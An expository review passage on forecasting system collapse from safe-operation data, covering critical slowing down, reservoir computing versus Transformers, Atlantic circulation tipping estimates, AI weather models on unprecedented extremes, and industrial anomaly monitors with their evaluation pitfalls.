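The autocorrelation, or correlation between readings taken a time Δ*t* apart, is e^(−*α*Δ*t*), where *α* is the recovery rate. If *α* falls from 1 per month to 0.25, a disturbance takes four times as long to fade, the variance quadruples, and the autocorrelation of monthly readings rises from 0.37 to 0.78. This slowing of recovery as *α* approaches zero is called critical slowing down, and at zero the system no longer recovers from disturbances.

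Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, use a standard formula for how a stable state disappears:

d*x*/d*t* = −*A*(*x* − *m*)² − *λ*

The control setting *λ* is negative in the safe regime, and its critical parameter is zero. There is a stable equilibrium at *m* + √(|*λ*|/*A*) and an unstable one at *m* − √(|*λ*|/*A*). They meet and vanish when *λ* reaches zero. The slope of the formula at the stable equilibrium gives

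*α* = 2√(*A*|*λ*|)

The recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the critical parameter, so most of the slowing comes late. Halfway to the critical parameter, the recovery rate is still 71% of its starting value and the variance has risen by only 41%. At nine-tenths of the way, the variance has roughly tripled. Flutter engineers have a similar problem when damping shows no trend until the aircraft is already flying fast.

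Detecting the change also takes a long record. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted this model to Atlantic temperatures and estimated that the control setting takes 133 years to drift from its original value to the critical value. With a 50-year window of data, they could detect a rise in variance only in about the last 59 of those years. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation at that point would take a 75-year window. Variance is therefore the more sensitive sign, but it also rises if the disturbances get stronger.

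### Collapses that give no such warning

*Melancholia States of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (2024) distinguishes three causes of a sudden transition, which often occur together. The first is the gradual loss of stability described above. The second is noise, since a large enough disturbance can push a system into a different state even though its recovery rate has not changed. The third is a setting that changes too fast. The system may then fail to keep up with its moving equilibrium and end up in another state, although the same change made more slowly would have been harmless.

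Noise can also trigger a collapse before a gradual one would occur. In Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's model, the average wait for a noise-driven collapse is about 340,000 years when *λ* is −1.2, where the rise in variance first becomes detectable. At −0.4, the wait is about 47 years, shorter than the window needed to measure the variance. The useful warning period therefore ends about 20 years before *λ* reaches zero.

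Chaotic systems never settle or repeat, so they have no equilibrium to recover to. *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse* (Kong, Fan and colleagues, 2020) studies collapses that occur when a chaotic attractor grows until it touches the edge of its basin. Past that point, the system can keep fluctuating as before for a long time and then suddenly collapse. During this delay, every measurable quantity looks essentially the same as in a system that will never collapse.

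### Training a reservoir at safe settings

Kong and colleagues tried to predict such collapses with reservoir computing, which uses a network of several hundred to a few thousand units with fixed random connections. The state of the network, *r*, changes at each time step according to

*r*(next) = (1 − *a*) · *r* + *a* · tanh(*W r* + *W*(in) *x* + *W*(p)(*p* + *p*₀))

where *x* is the latest measurement of the system and *p* is the control setting. The matrices *W*, *W*(in) and *W*(p) are random and never change, and *a* and *p*₀ are constants. Training adjusts only the output weights, which turn *r* into a prediction of the next measurement. This is a form of linear regression and takes seconds.

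The researchers train the network on recordings from a few safe settings, along with the value of *p* for each one. They then replace the real measurements with the network's own predictions, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. The network now generates its own motion, so they can set *p* to an untried value and see whether that motion collapses.

One test used a simulated food chain of a resource, a consumer and a predator. The control setting *K* is how much of the resource the environment can support, and the predator dies out when *K* exceeds 0.99976. The 500 reservoirs trained at *K* = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 put this threshold at 0.9997 on average, with a spread of 0.0004. Their predictions of how long the predator would survive just past the threshold averaged 1,350 time units, against a true value of 1,330. Individual reservoirs can make large errors, so Kong and colleagues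 recommend averaging the predictions of many.

As the two-reactor argument implies, this success depends on the assumption that the system's response to *K* continues smoothly past the training settings, in a way the reservoir's equations can reproduce.

### Reservoirs against Transformers

Many kinds of model can forecast well at safe settings, but they may not be able to predict collapse. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (Zhai, Grebogi and Lai, 2026) compared reservoirs with Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on the food chain, the Ikeda map (a model of light in an optical cavity), the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation (which describes unstable flame fronts) and a model of voltage collapse in a power grid. The researchers trained each model on three safe settings, gave it the control setting as an input, and repeated the training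 50 times for each system.

The Transformers and the reservoirs both forecast the safe motion well. For the first three systems, the forecasts stayed reasonably accurate for four to five Lyapunov times. A Lyapunov time is roughly how long a small error takes to triple. At a test setting just past the critical parameter value, however, the Transformers never predicted collapse and instead continued the kind of fluctuations found in their training data. The reservoirs usually predicted the collapse, though a few runs kept fluctuating.

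Zhai and colleagues then raised the setting step by step to see whether each model would predict a collapse. They searched a wider range for the Transformers, which responded less to the setting. The table gives the share of runs that predicted collapse anywhere in the search and the average setting at which they did.

| System | Training settings | True critical parameter | Reservoirs | Transformers |
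|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Food chain | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.99976 | 100%, at 0.99986 | 38%, at 1.14958 |
| Power grid | 2.98968, 2.98973, 2.98978 | 2.98983 | 100%, at 2.98983 | 0.1%, at 3.02578 |
| Ikeda map | 0.91, 0.94, 0.97 | 1.0027 | 100%, at 1.0073 | 0% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 196, 197, 198 | 200.04 | 94%, at 200.163 | 30%, at 200.332 |

In the food chain, the Transformers that predicted a collapse put it about 16 times too far beyond the last training setting. An operator who relied on them would have driven the predator extinct long before reaching the predicted limit. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, the 30% that predicted a collapse were off by only about 14% of the distance from the last training setting to the actual collapse. The main problem there was that the other 70% predicted no collapse.

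Neither more data nor a different network size helped. Zhai and colleagues trained Transformers on 21 to 31 safe settings in each of the first three systems and tried networks ranging from 670,000 to 15 million adjustable weights. Two large pretrained forecasting models, PANDA and Chronos-2, also failed on the food chain.

Zhai and colleagues suggest that a reservoir succeeds because it is a dynamical system, whose long-run motion can change or disappear as *p* changes. By contrast, a Transformer computes the next value from a limited number of recent values, and may learn to treat *p* as a minor adjustment to a familiar pattern. They call this explanation heuristic. The comparison also favored the reservoirs, because their design settings were tuned separately for each system, while the Transformers used the same settings for the first three systems.

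A larger limitation is that the search began just above the true critical parameter, so a reservoir that wrongly collapsed at a safe setting would have appeared almost perfectly accurate. The earlier tests by Kong and colleagues are somewhat reassuring because their averages were close to the true values without this restriction. But both studies used only systems that do collapse, so neither measured how often a reservoir predicts a collapse in a system that has none.

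### How far the forecasts reach

In the food chain, the training settings span 0.02, and the collapse begins 0.00976 beyond the last one, which is about half the width of the training range. The distance is also about half the training range for the power grid and the Ikeda map, and one full range for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. These extrapolations are short, and Kong and colleagues expect errors to grow with distance from the training settings.

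*Extrapolating tipping points and simulating non-stationary dynamics of complex systems* (Köglmayr and Räth, 2023) tests a variant that uses polynomials in place of the random network on the food chain. In its version of the food chain, the predator disappears at 1.0005 and returns at 1.04. The model predicted 0.99875 and 1.027, so the error was much larger for the return, the more distant of the two changes.

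*Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics* (Patel and Ott, 2022) shows that predicting a transition depends on how much of the control setting's range the training data cover, as well as how close they come to the boundary. The reservoir was trained on recordings made while the setting drifted, without receiving its value as input. One test used the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection, whose regular motion becomes chaotic when a setting passes about 166. When the setting drifted from about 154 to 162 during training, the reservoir predicted the change, somewhat late. When it drifted only from 165.5 to 165.6, the reservoir predicted that regular motion would continue indefinitely. The second recording ended much closer to the boundary, but the remaining distance was about four times the range it covered.

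Adding random disturbances to the second system turned a failed forecast into a successful one. The disturbances repeatedly pushed the system off its regular path, so the recording showed how it behaved near that path. In the Ikeda map, disturbances sometimes pushed the system briefly into the larger region it would later occupy. Forecasts of its later behavior were unreliable without these rare excursions. An operator who suppresses every fluctuation may therefore remove the information needed for a forecast.

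Patel and Ott also report a case where the reservoir failed. The Lorenz system can rest at an equilibrium while a separate chaotic attractor exists far away. Without noise, the reservoir predicted that the system would stay at the equilibrium after the true system had left it. With noise, it predicted the departure, but its forecast then went to extreme values. This fits the theorem that data from one basin cannot, in general, reveal what happens in another. Adding a physical model fixed the problem, even though two of the model's constants were badly wrong and neither the reservoir nor the model could make a useful forecast alone.

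Tuning can determine whether a forecast includes a collapse. Patel and Ott's reservoir missed a transition it had otherwise predicted when they chose its design settings only for accurate short-term forecasts. They got better results by also checking whether long simulated runs had the right overall distribution of values. Both checks use only data from before the transition. In Köglmayr and Räth's food-chain model, setting one scaling constant too high removed the extinction from the forecast. In their power-grid model, a bad value of this constant also produced the wrong behavior at some training settings, so safe data could expose the mistake.

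### Extending a learned recovery rate

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points*, combine reservoirs with critical slowing down. Their method does not require the control setting as an input. They train a reservoir on one window of data, find its equilibrium, and calculate how quickly it returns there after a small push. Repeating this for later windows gives a series of recovery rates. They fit a curve to the series and extend the curve to zero, much as flutter engineers extend damping. For regular cycles and chaotic motion they use other measures of stability.

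In simulations, the estimated rates closely followed the true ones, and the extended curves predicted the transition date accurately once it was near enough. Some noise is necessary, because a system without it stays at its equilibrium and its recovery can't be observed, but too much noise hides the trend. Prediction was harder in the chaotic Lorenz system, where the true stability measure stayed positive and then dropped suddenly to zero, so there was no steady trend to extend. Li and colleagues recommend a wide warning threshold in such cases, but it is difficult to know how wide without seeing a transition.

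They also tested the method on eight real records, including voltage data from before a power-grid failure and Mediterranean sediments. It had the highest or nearly the highest AUROC on each. However, every record ended in a transition, and the score measured only whether the warning was stronger in the final stretch than earlier, so these tests don't show whether the method can distinguish a system about to collapse from one that would remain safe.

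### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Fresh water from rain, rivers and melting ice makes the northern surface water lighter, which could stop it from sinking and shut the circulation down. Nobody has observed such a collapse directly, so forecasters have only observations from the safe regime.

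Because continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used a substitute, the sea surface temperature south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020. They subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. The variance and autocorrelation of the resulting series had been above their original levels since about 1970. Assuming that the control setting approaches its critical value at a steady rate, they estimated a collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% interval of 2037 to 2109. Their preprint had given 2057, with an interval of 2034 to 2128.

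*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) argues that such dates are unreliable even if the circulation is approaching a tipping point. One problem is that the coverage of ocean measurements has changed over time and researchers have had to fill gaps. If they fill early gaps with smooth values, the variance can rise as coverage improves, even if the ocean has not changed. TerraDaily reports that different temperature-based proxies and datasets gave dates from 2050 to 8065. The 95% interval from Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen covers only statistical uncertainty within one model and one dataset, so it can be far narrower than that range.

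Later forecasts have nevertheless given similar dates. *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Panahi, Kong and colleagues, 2024) estimates 2040 to 2065. Li and colleagues estimate about 2064 from temperature and salinity since 1900, or before mid-century if they fit only the trend since 1996. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Li and colleagues and Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen both use temperatures from the same part of the Atlantic and assume that a downward trend in stability will continue until it reaches zero.

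Physical evidence offers another way to judge the danger. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) simulates a collapse in a complex climate model and finds that the statistical warning signs depend on which years are analyzed. It proposes monitoring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and concludes that the circulation is on course to tip. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) uses a detailed ocean simulation in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites have shown the Gulf Stream drifting north since 1993, though more slowly than in that jump. These signs have a physical explanation, but they are reliable only if the real ocean would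 collapse in the same way as the simulations.

The evidence supports concern about a collapse much better than it supports any particular date. A record can show that the circulation is losing stability without showing how much stability remains. It also cannot rule out that noise will cause a collapse before the remaining stability is gone.

### A blind test that includes systems that stay safe

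Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by giving forecasters records of safe operation from many simulated systems, only some of which later collapse. The forecasters would fix their methods in advance, then predict whether each system will collapse and at what setting. The researchers would count both false alarms and missed failures, and vary the distance to collapse from half the width of the training range to several times that width. Some collapses should come from noise or rapid change. The systems that stay safe should come from realistic models, so the test measures how often a realistic collapse leaves a trace in safe data.

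*Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) contains part of such a test. It compares 50,000 simulated records in which the Atlantic circulation collapses with others in which it survives. The usual warning signs could not distinguish the two groups 200 years before the collapse, and the strength of the circulation did not differ clearly until shortly before it. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found up to 250 years of warning in a different climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. A fair test of the published dates would give forecasters only the kind of record available for the real ocean, about 150 years of surface temperatures with many of the early readings missing.

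## Whether learned models hold up when extremes are left out of training

Researchers can run a simpler blind test on any record that already contains extremes. They remove the extremes, train a model on the rest, and compare its forecasts of the removed extremes with the record. If this model forecasts them poorly but one trained on the full record forecasts them well, the missing range is the likely cause, because the models differ only in the range of their training data.

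Weather suits this test because decades of records include many extremes and physical models offer a comparison. Forecasting a storm stronger than any in the training data raises the same difficulty as predicting a failure from data collected only under safe operation.

### A network trained without strong storms

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and uses each prediction as its next input. The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, for 1979 to 2015. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centers, so Sun and colleagues removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This roughly amounts to removing all storms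 of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale.

Leaving out the strong storms removed a quarter of the data, and having less data might by itself have made the forecasts worse. As a control, the researchers trained other networks on data that lacked a random quarter of the moments but kept every strong storm. They trained five networks on each dataset and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

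Networks trained on the full data and the control networks both forecast these storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. Networks trained without strong tropical storms followed the first day of strengthening, but then their forecast strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. Their forecasts went about 8 hPa past the edge of their tropical training data, compared with at least 18 hPa for the real storms. When a forecast began with a storm already beyond that edge, the networks predicted it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

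By the usual measures, the networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker storms, and even the tracks of strong storms. An engineer who had only weak storms for validation could not have told the two kinds of network apart.

A missing physical rule does not seem to explain the failure. In a real cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air inward nearly balances the forces that push it outward. Within 200 km of the center, forecasts from the full and the reduced networks violated this balance to about the same degree, but only the reduced networks missed the strong storms. So enforcing the balance during training might not help.

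Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet, an older model, partly because it takes relatively little compute to train, though training all 25 networks still took about 700 GPU-days. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way.

### Strong storms from somewhere else

The forecasts improved when the training data included strong storms from another ocean. Sun and colleagues trained some networks without the strong storms of the western Pacific, and others without those of the North Atlantic. These networks predicted strengthening for every Category 5 storm in the ocean whose strong storms had been left out, often to pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data.

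The training data without strong tropical storms still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the model predict strong tropical storms. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that water vapor releases as it condenses.

Learning from other regions can also explain some impressive forecasts of real events. In April 2024, average rainfall over the area around Dubai reached 60 mm in 12 hours, nearly twice that area's maximum in the training data (33 mm). In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, had predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The models' training data contained many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as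 much rain or more. Sun and colleagues call learning from such storms translocation, to distinguish it from extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai.

To test this explanation, they briefly retrained GraphCast on data with rain from similar storms elsewhere capped at 30 mm. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, though it still predicted the wind and pressure patterns correctly. The original forecast therefore did depend on storms in other regions. The result is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because the retraining data still contained the powerful storms but with falsely low rainfall, which trained the model to predict too little rain. Removing the storms, as in the FourCastNet experiment, would be a better test, but it would require training GraphCast from scratch, which is very expensive.

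GraphCast also underpredicted extreme rainfall within its training range. For five storms that brought 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although the training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this to smoothing. Networks learn large patterns more easily than small ones, and training penalizes a slightly misplaced sharp peak twice, once where the model put it and once where the rain fell. A forecast that is too weak therefore doesn't prove that extrapolation failed, so the experiment needs a control whose training data includes the extremes.

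### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used naturally occurring records instead of removing data. For each small patch of land and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, then collected every case in 2020 that went beyond those values. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can break records in many neighboring patches. They compared three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the leading physical model, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs.

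The learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over the whole year, but HRES did better on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records, and they made the hot ones too cool and the cold ones too warm. Data from 2018 showed the same pattern.

The learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. If a model could never forecast above the old record, its forecast would be at least 1 degree too low when the temperature beat the record by 1 degree, and at least 5 degrees too low when the margin was 5. The learned models showed a similar pattern, but their errors grew less steeply. HRES had nearly the same error for cold records whatever the margin, and it only mildly underestimated the largest heat and wind records. The learned models also tended to miss the same events, so agreement among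 them would have been weak evidence that a forecast was right.

Some of this pattern would appear even in a model that extrapolates perfectly. These learned models are typically trained to minimize squared error, so when the future is uncertain they learn to predict the average outcome. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, the best forecast is 40°C, which will be 2 degrees too low whenever the temperature reaches 42°C. Evaluating only record-breaking days selects many such cases. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by also comparing HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. A real extrapolation problem is therefore likely, but we can't tell how large it is from the error curve alone.

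Engelke and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Pasche and others that also found learned models did worse than physical ones on record-breaking weather. They add that Martel and others (2025) describe similar difficulties with peak river flows. Rivers would be a good test case for comparing extrapolation with translocation, because an unprecedented flood on one river may resemble a past flood on another. Researchers could remove the largest floods from one river's record, then from every river's record, and measure how much worse the forecasts become in each case.

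### The hurricane forecasts of 2026

Learned models have nevertheless become some of the best hurricane forecasters. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by September, Google DeepMind's model had predicted the year's storm tracks more accurately than any other public model or the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. A week before Hurricane Isaias formed, the model also indicated that the storm, which hit the southeastern United States in October, could develop.

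These successes are compatible with the FourCastNet result because DeepMind's training data include strong storms. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained the model on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. For each test year, they retrained it on data up to the end of the previous year. They say their results challenge the view that machine learning performs poorly on extremes, and they credit training on the cyclone records with overcoming the scarcity of examples. The results are good evidence that a model can forecast new storms of a kind it has learned from, but they do not show how it would perform without those examples, which anyone with only safe records lacks.

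Track forecasts are an especially weak test of extrapolation because large-scale winds steer a storm, and those winds can be ordinary even when the storm is extreme. This is probably why FourCastNet could predict the tracks of Category 5 storms although it had not trained on any storm above Category 2.

Storm strength is harder to forecast, and the results depend on the training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the weather maps predicted by FGN, a DeepMind model of the same type. FGN located the storm better than ECMWF's physical forecasts for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but its peak winds were too weak, and the physical model's were more accurate. FGN was trained mainly on ERA5, which understates the peak winds of cyclones. Alet and colleagues also trained their model on the wind speeds in cyclone records, and its three-day forecasts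 of storm strength were on average 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialized US physical model.

### An unfamiliar fault on a power grid

Power grid operators want to know in advance whether the grid would stay stable after a particular fault, such as a short circuit. Simulating every fault under every condition takes too long, so they train models on a list of likely faults. The models may then predict poorly for a fault that is not on the list. Arowolo, Yang and Cremer (2026) studied this problem in *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model*, using a simulated grid with 68 nodes and 22 faults. Each fault is a short circuit at one node that lasts a tenth of a second and ends when the grid disconnects a line. The training data include unstable cases, so they are not safe-only, but they contain no examples of the fault under test.

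Arowolo and colleagues described each fault's location by its electrical distance from eight reference nodes, so a model can predict a new fault's effect by interpolating between faults it was trained on. If the faults were only numbered, a model trained on the first 21 would have no way to relate them to the 22nd.

Describing faults by coordinates worked much better than giving them arbitrary numbers when one fault was held out at a time. However, 20 of the 22 faults share a node with at least one other, so the training data usually still included examples with exactly the same coordinates. When every fault at a node was held out, coordinates were only slightly better than arbitrary numbers, so describing a new condition helps much only if the training data include cases close to it.

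Arowolo and colleagues then added ten labeled simulations of the new fault and extended the coordinates to reflect which line the grid disconnects. Balanced accuracy reached 87% for a new fault and 80% for a fault at a new node. The model still classed about 16% of unstable cases as stable for a new fault, and about 22% for a fault at a new node. In this setting, ten simulations take roughly two seconds of computing.

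### What made the difference

A value falling outside its previous range was a poor predictor of forecast failure. The successful forecasts had training examples of the same process at similar strength, and inputs that let the model connect those examples to the new case. The forecast of Dubai's rainfall met both conditions. When FourCastNet was trained without strong tropical storms, its training data included only weaker ones, along with equally low pressures from a different process.

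The temperature records fit this account less well. The learned models underestimated record highs even though a record in one place is often an ordinary temperature somewhere else, so having comparable examples from other places does not guarantee a good forecast. Smoothing may partly explain the underestimates, and the same temperature can also arise in different ways in different climates.

### A withholding test for a particular system

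An operator can run a version of this experiment on safe records. Suppose a plant has measured its spare cooling capacity in batches from 200°F to 300°F. An engineer trains one model only on batches below 280°F and a control model on the same number of batches from the full range. Both should start from random weights, because a pretrained model may already have learned from the withheld range. The engineer then uses both models to predict the capacity in other batches between 280°F and 300°F. If the first model does much worse than the control, the engineer has good reason not to trust the same method above 300°F. Repeating the test with cutoffs of 260°F and 240°F shows how quickly the error grows with distance from the training data.

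A good result would be much less informative, because a model could forecast the cliff reactor's withheld batches perfectly and still miss its failure.

To test whether a method can predict the failure itself, the engineer needs failures to withhold, usually from a physical simulator or a small test rig. The engineer can then run the blind test proposed earlier for collapsing systems, adding a control model trained on both safe and failed runs. If the safe-only model places the failure boundary nearly as well as the control, the method has passed for that kind of failure, at least in the simulator or rig. If it does much worse, the engineer can train on the simulated failures instead. Sun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest adding extremes generated by physical models to the training data for weather models.

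## Whether unfamiliar operation is dangerous operation

An alarm for unfamiliar states protects a plant only if dangerous states usually look unfamiliar, and staff will heed it only if the states it flags are often dangerous. A conformal threshold limits how often the alarm interrupts normal operation, but it doesn't guarantee either condition. Industrial plants are a good place to check both, because engineers there have trained monitors on normal operation for decades.

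### Two statistics from normal records

A large plant has dozens of sensors, and many of their readings rise and fall together. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few combinations of readings, called components, that account for most of this variation. The engineer first rescales each reading to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the normal records. If *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the values of the components at some moment, and *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on are their variances in the normal records, then

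*T*² = *t*₁²/*λ*₁ + *t*₂²/*λ*₂ + …

This T-squared statistic measures how far the plant has moved along its usual directions of variation. The residual statistic measures what the components leave out:

*Q* = |*x* − *x̂*|²

where *x* is the full set of readings and *x̂* is the best reconstruction of it from the components alone.

Suppose flow and pressure normally rise and fall together, so that one component with a variance of 2 describes both. If both are three standard deviations above average, *T*² is 9 and *Q* is 0. If flow is one standard deviation above average and pressure is one below, *T*² is 0 and *Q* is 2. Each reading in the second case is ordinary by itself, but the combination is new. Neither statistic measures danger, since the first case could be a busy day and the second could be either a leak or a recalibrated pressure gauge.

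*OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents that run a simulated chemical plant, uses a typical monitor. The monitor was trained on 3,040 samples of normal operation, covering about 25 hours, and raises an alarm only when a statistic exceeds a threshold set at or above its 99th percentile. The samples include steady running at 70% and 85% of full throughput, so slowing the plant down should not trigger an alarm by itself. Many newer monitors replace PCA with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings and then reconstructs them. The reconstruction error serves the same purpose as *Q*, but an autoencoder can also learn curved relationships.

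### Harmless changes that look abnormal

Much of the test data for such monitors comes from two small working water systems in Singapore. SWaT treats water in six stages and has 51 sensors and actuators, while WADI distributes water and has 123. According to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), the SWaT record has seven normal days followed by four days with 36 staged attacks, and WADI's has 14 normal days and two days with 15 attacks. Researchers train the monitors on the normal days and test them on the rest.

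Between SWaT's records, the baselines of its chemical analyzers drifted by 18 standard deviations. One sensor that has drifted this far adds 324 to the sum of squared deviations, while 51 independent readings that all behave normally contribute a total of 51 on average. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* leaves the analyzers out of training, which prevents false alarms from this drift but also makes the monitor miss any attack that only the analyzers would register. WADI has a similar problem. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) notes that one of its channels was recalibrated between the normal and attack records, and caps every deviation at 10 standard deviations to limit the effect.

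Switching a plant from wired to wireless communication can trigger false alarms even when its process stays the same. *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026) simulates this switch, and Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports that radio interference raised the standard deviation of the time between messages from under 0.5 milliseconds to over 1.4, enough to cause false alarms in monitors that watch timing. Sobonski and Roedig (2024), in *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods*, found that simple detectors performed very well on a simulated autoclave but that fluctuating environmental conditions were a significant challenge.

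Plants also change what they make. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used for over three decades, can produce two liquids in different proportions. Its 52 variables consist of 41 measurements and 11 control settings, according to *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025). The usual dataset covers normal operation and 20 simulated faults, according to *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026). An extended version covers 28 faults.

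*Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (Islam and Carden, 2026) compares one autoencoder trained on normal data from three product mixes with three autoencoders each trained on a single mix. The two approaches did about equally well on the standard faults. In a further test, with product changes standing in for attacks, the shared autoencoder missed 77.8% of the scenarios, while the separate ones caught them all.

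But a change of product is harmless if the operators ordered it. In that case, the separate autoencoders' perfect score would be a 100% false-alarm rate, and the shared autoencoder would be correct not to raise an alarm when it missed the change. Someone has to tell the monitor which product the plant is meant to make, because the sensor readings do not contain that information. Even with the right product selected, this experiment's 95th-percentile alarm limit and three-minute reading interval would produce about 24 false alarms a day.

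### Faults that a controller hides

A feedback controller measures a variable and adjusts something else to keep that variable at its set point, so the most closely watched variable is a poor indicator of trouble.

If the reaction in the reactor with mineral scale in its cooling jacket releases 60 kilowatts, and the jacket can initially remove 150, the controller opens the coolant valve to 40%. Scale reduces the jacket's capacity by 1.5 kilowatts with each batch. By batch 50 the jacket can remove only 75 kilowatts, and the valve is 80% open. At batch 60 it is fully open. The reactor's temperature stays at its set point until then and begins to rise only afterward, so a monitor that tracks only temperature gives no warning until the spare cooling is gone.

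Adding the valve position helps, but the timing of the alarm then depends on the training data. If the engineer trains the monitor on the first 20 batches, in which the valve is never more than 50% open, the alarm may start soon after batch 20, with 60 kilowatts to spare. Training it on all 50 makes an 80% opening count as normal, so the alarm starts with less than 15 kilowatts left. The timing changes even though the failure boundary stays the same, because the unfamiliarity score measures distance from the training data rather than the distance to failure, which the operator needs to know.

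The Tennessee Eastman process includes a fault of this kind, a sudden change in the reactor's cooling water temperature. The controller soon brings the reactor back to its set point by changing the flow of cooling water, so most of the other variables look normal. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise finds that some faulty samples from this process lie close to normal ones, and notes that a detector trained on one way of running the plant may not work for another.

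An attacker can replay earlier normal sensor readings to hide that the process has become dangerous. A monitor that receives only those readings has no basis for raising an alarm.

### How scoring rules inflate results

Most tests on the water systems report an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of attacked moments that get an alarm:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

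Published scores for SWaT have risen but vary widely. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) lists 0.879 for PCA and 0.873 for an autoencoder. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025) reports that the two best methods exceed 0.97 on both water systems, and *ASTRO* (2026) reports 0.990 on SWaT and 0.789 on WADI. But *Detection of Cyber Attacks in Critical Infrastructure Systems Using Deep Learning Approaches* reports a best F1 score of only 0.509 on SWaT. Readers cannot compare these scores without knowing how each study prepared and scored the data.

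A common scoring rule called point adjustment can make a useless detector look excellent. If the detector raises an alarm on any reading during an attack, the rule counts every reading in that attack as detected. Suppose a record has 100,000 readings, including 30 attacks of 400 readings each, and a detector raises alarms at random on 1% of readings. Before adjustment, its recall is 1%, its precision is 12%, and its F1 score is about 0.02. But the chance of at least one alarm during an attack is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or 98%, so point adjustment raises recall to 98%, precision to 93%, and F1 to 0.96. *PhaseNet++* (2026) rejects this adjustment and sets its alarm limit from normal data alone.

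Scoring each moment separately is also flawed, because long attacks count for more. One attack in SWaT disrupted filtration for ten hours. If the other 34 attack periods lasted ten minutes each, a detector that caught only the long one would have a recall of 64%. If each attack counted equally, its recall would be 1 in 35, or 3%.

Some evaluations also use attacks to tune the detector. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) chose its design settings by F1 score on validation data. Computing that score requires labeled attacks, which a plant with only safe data does not have.

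The labels also record only that somebody interfered with the plant, not whether the interference brought it closer to failure. A few of the attacks in SWaT did not work as intended, but most evaluations still count it as a miss when a detector raises no alarm during them. Even a perfect F1 score would therefore not show whether the detector responds to danger.

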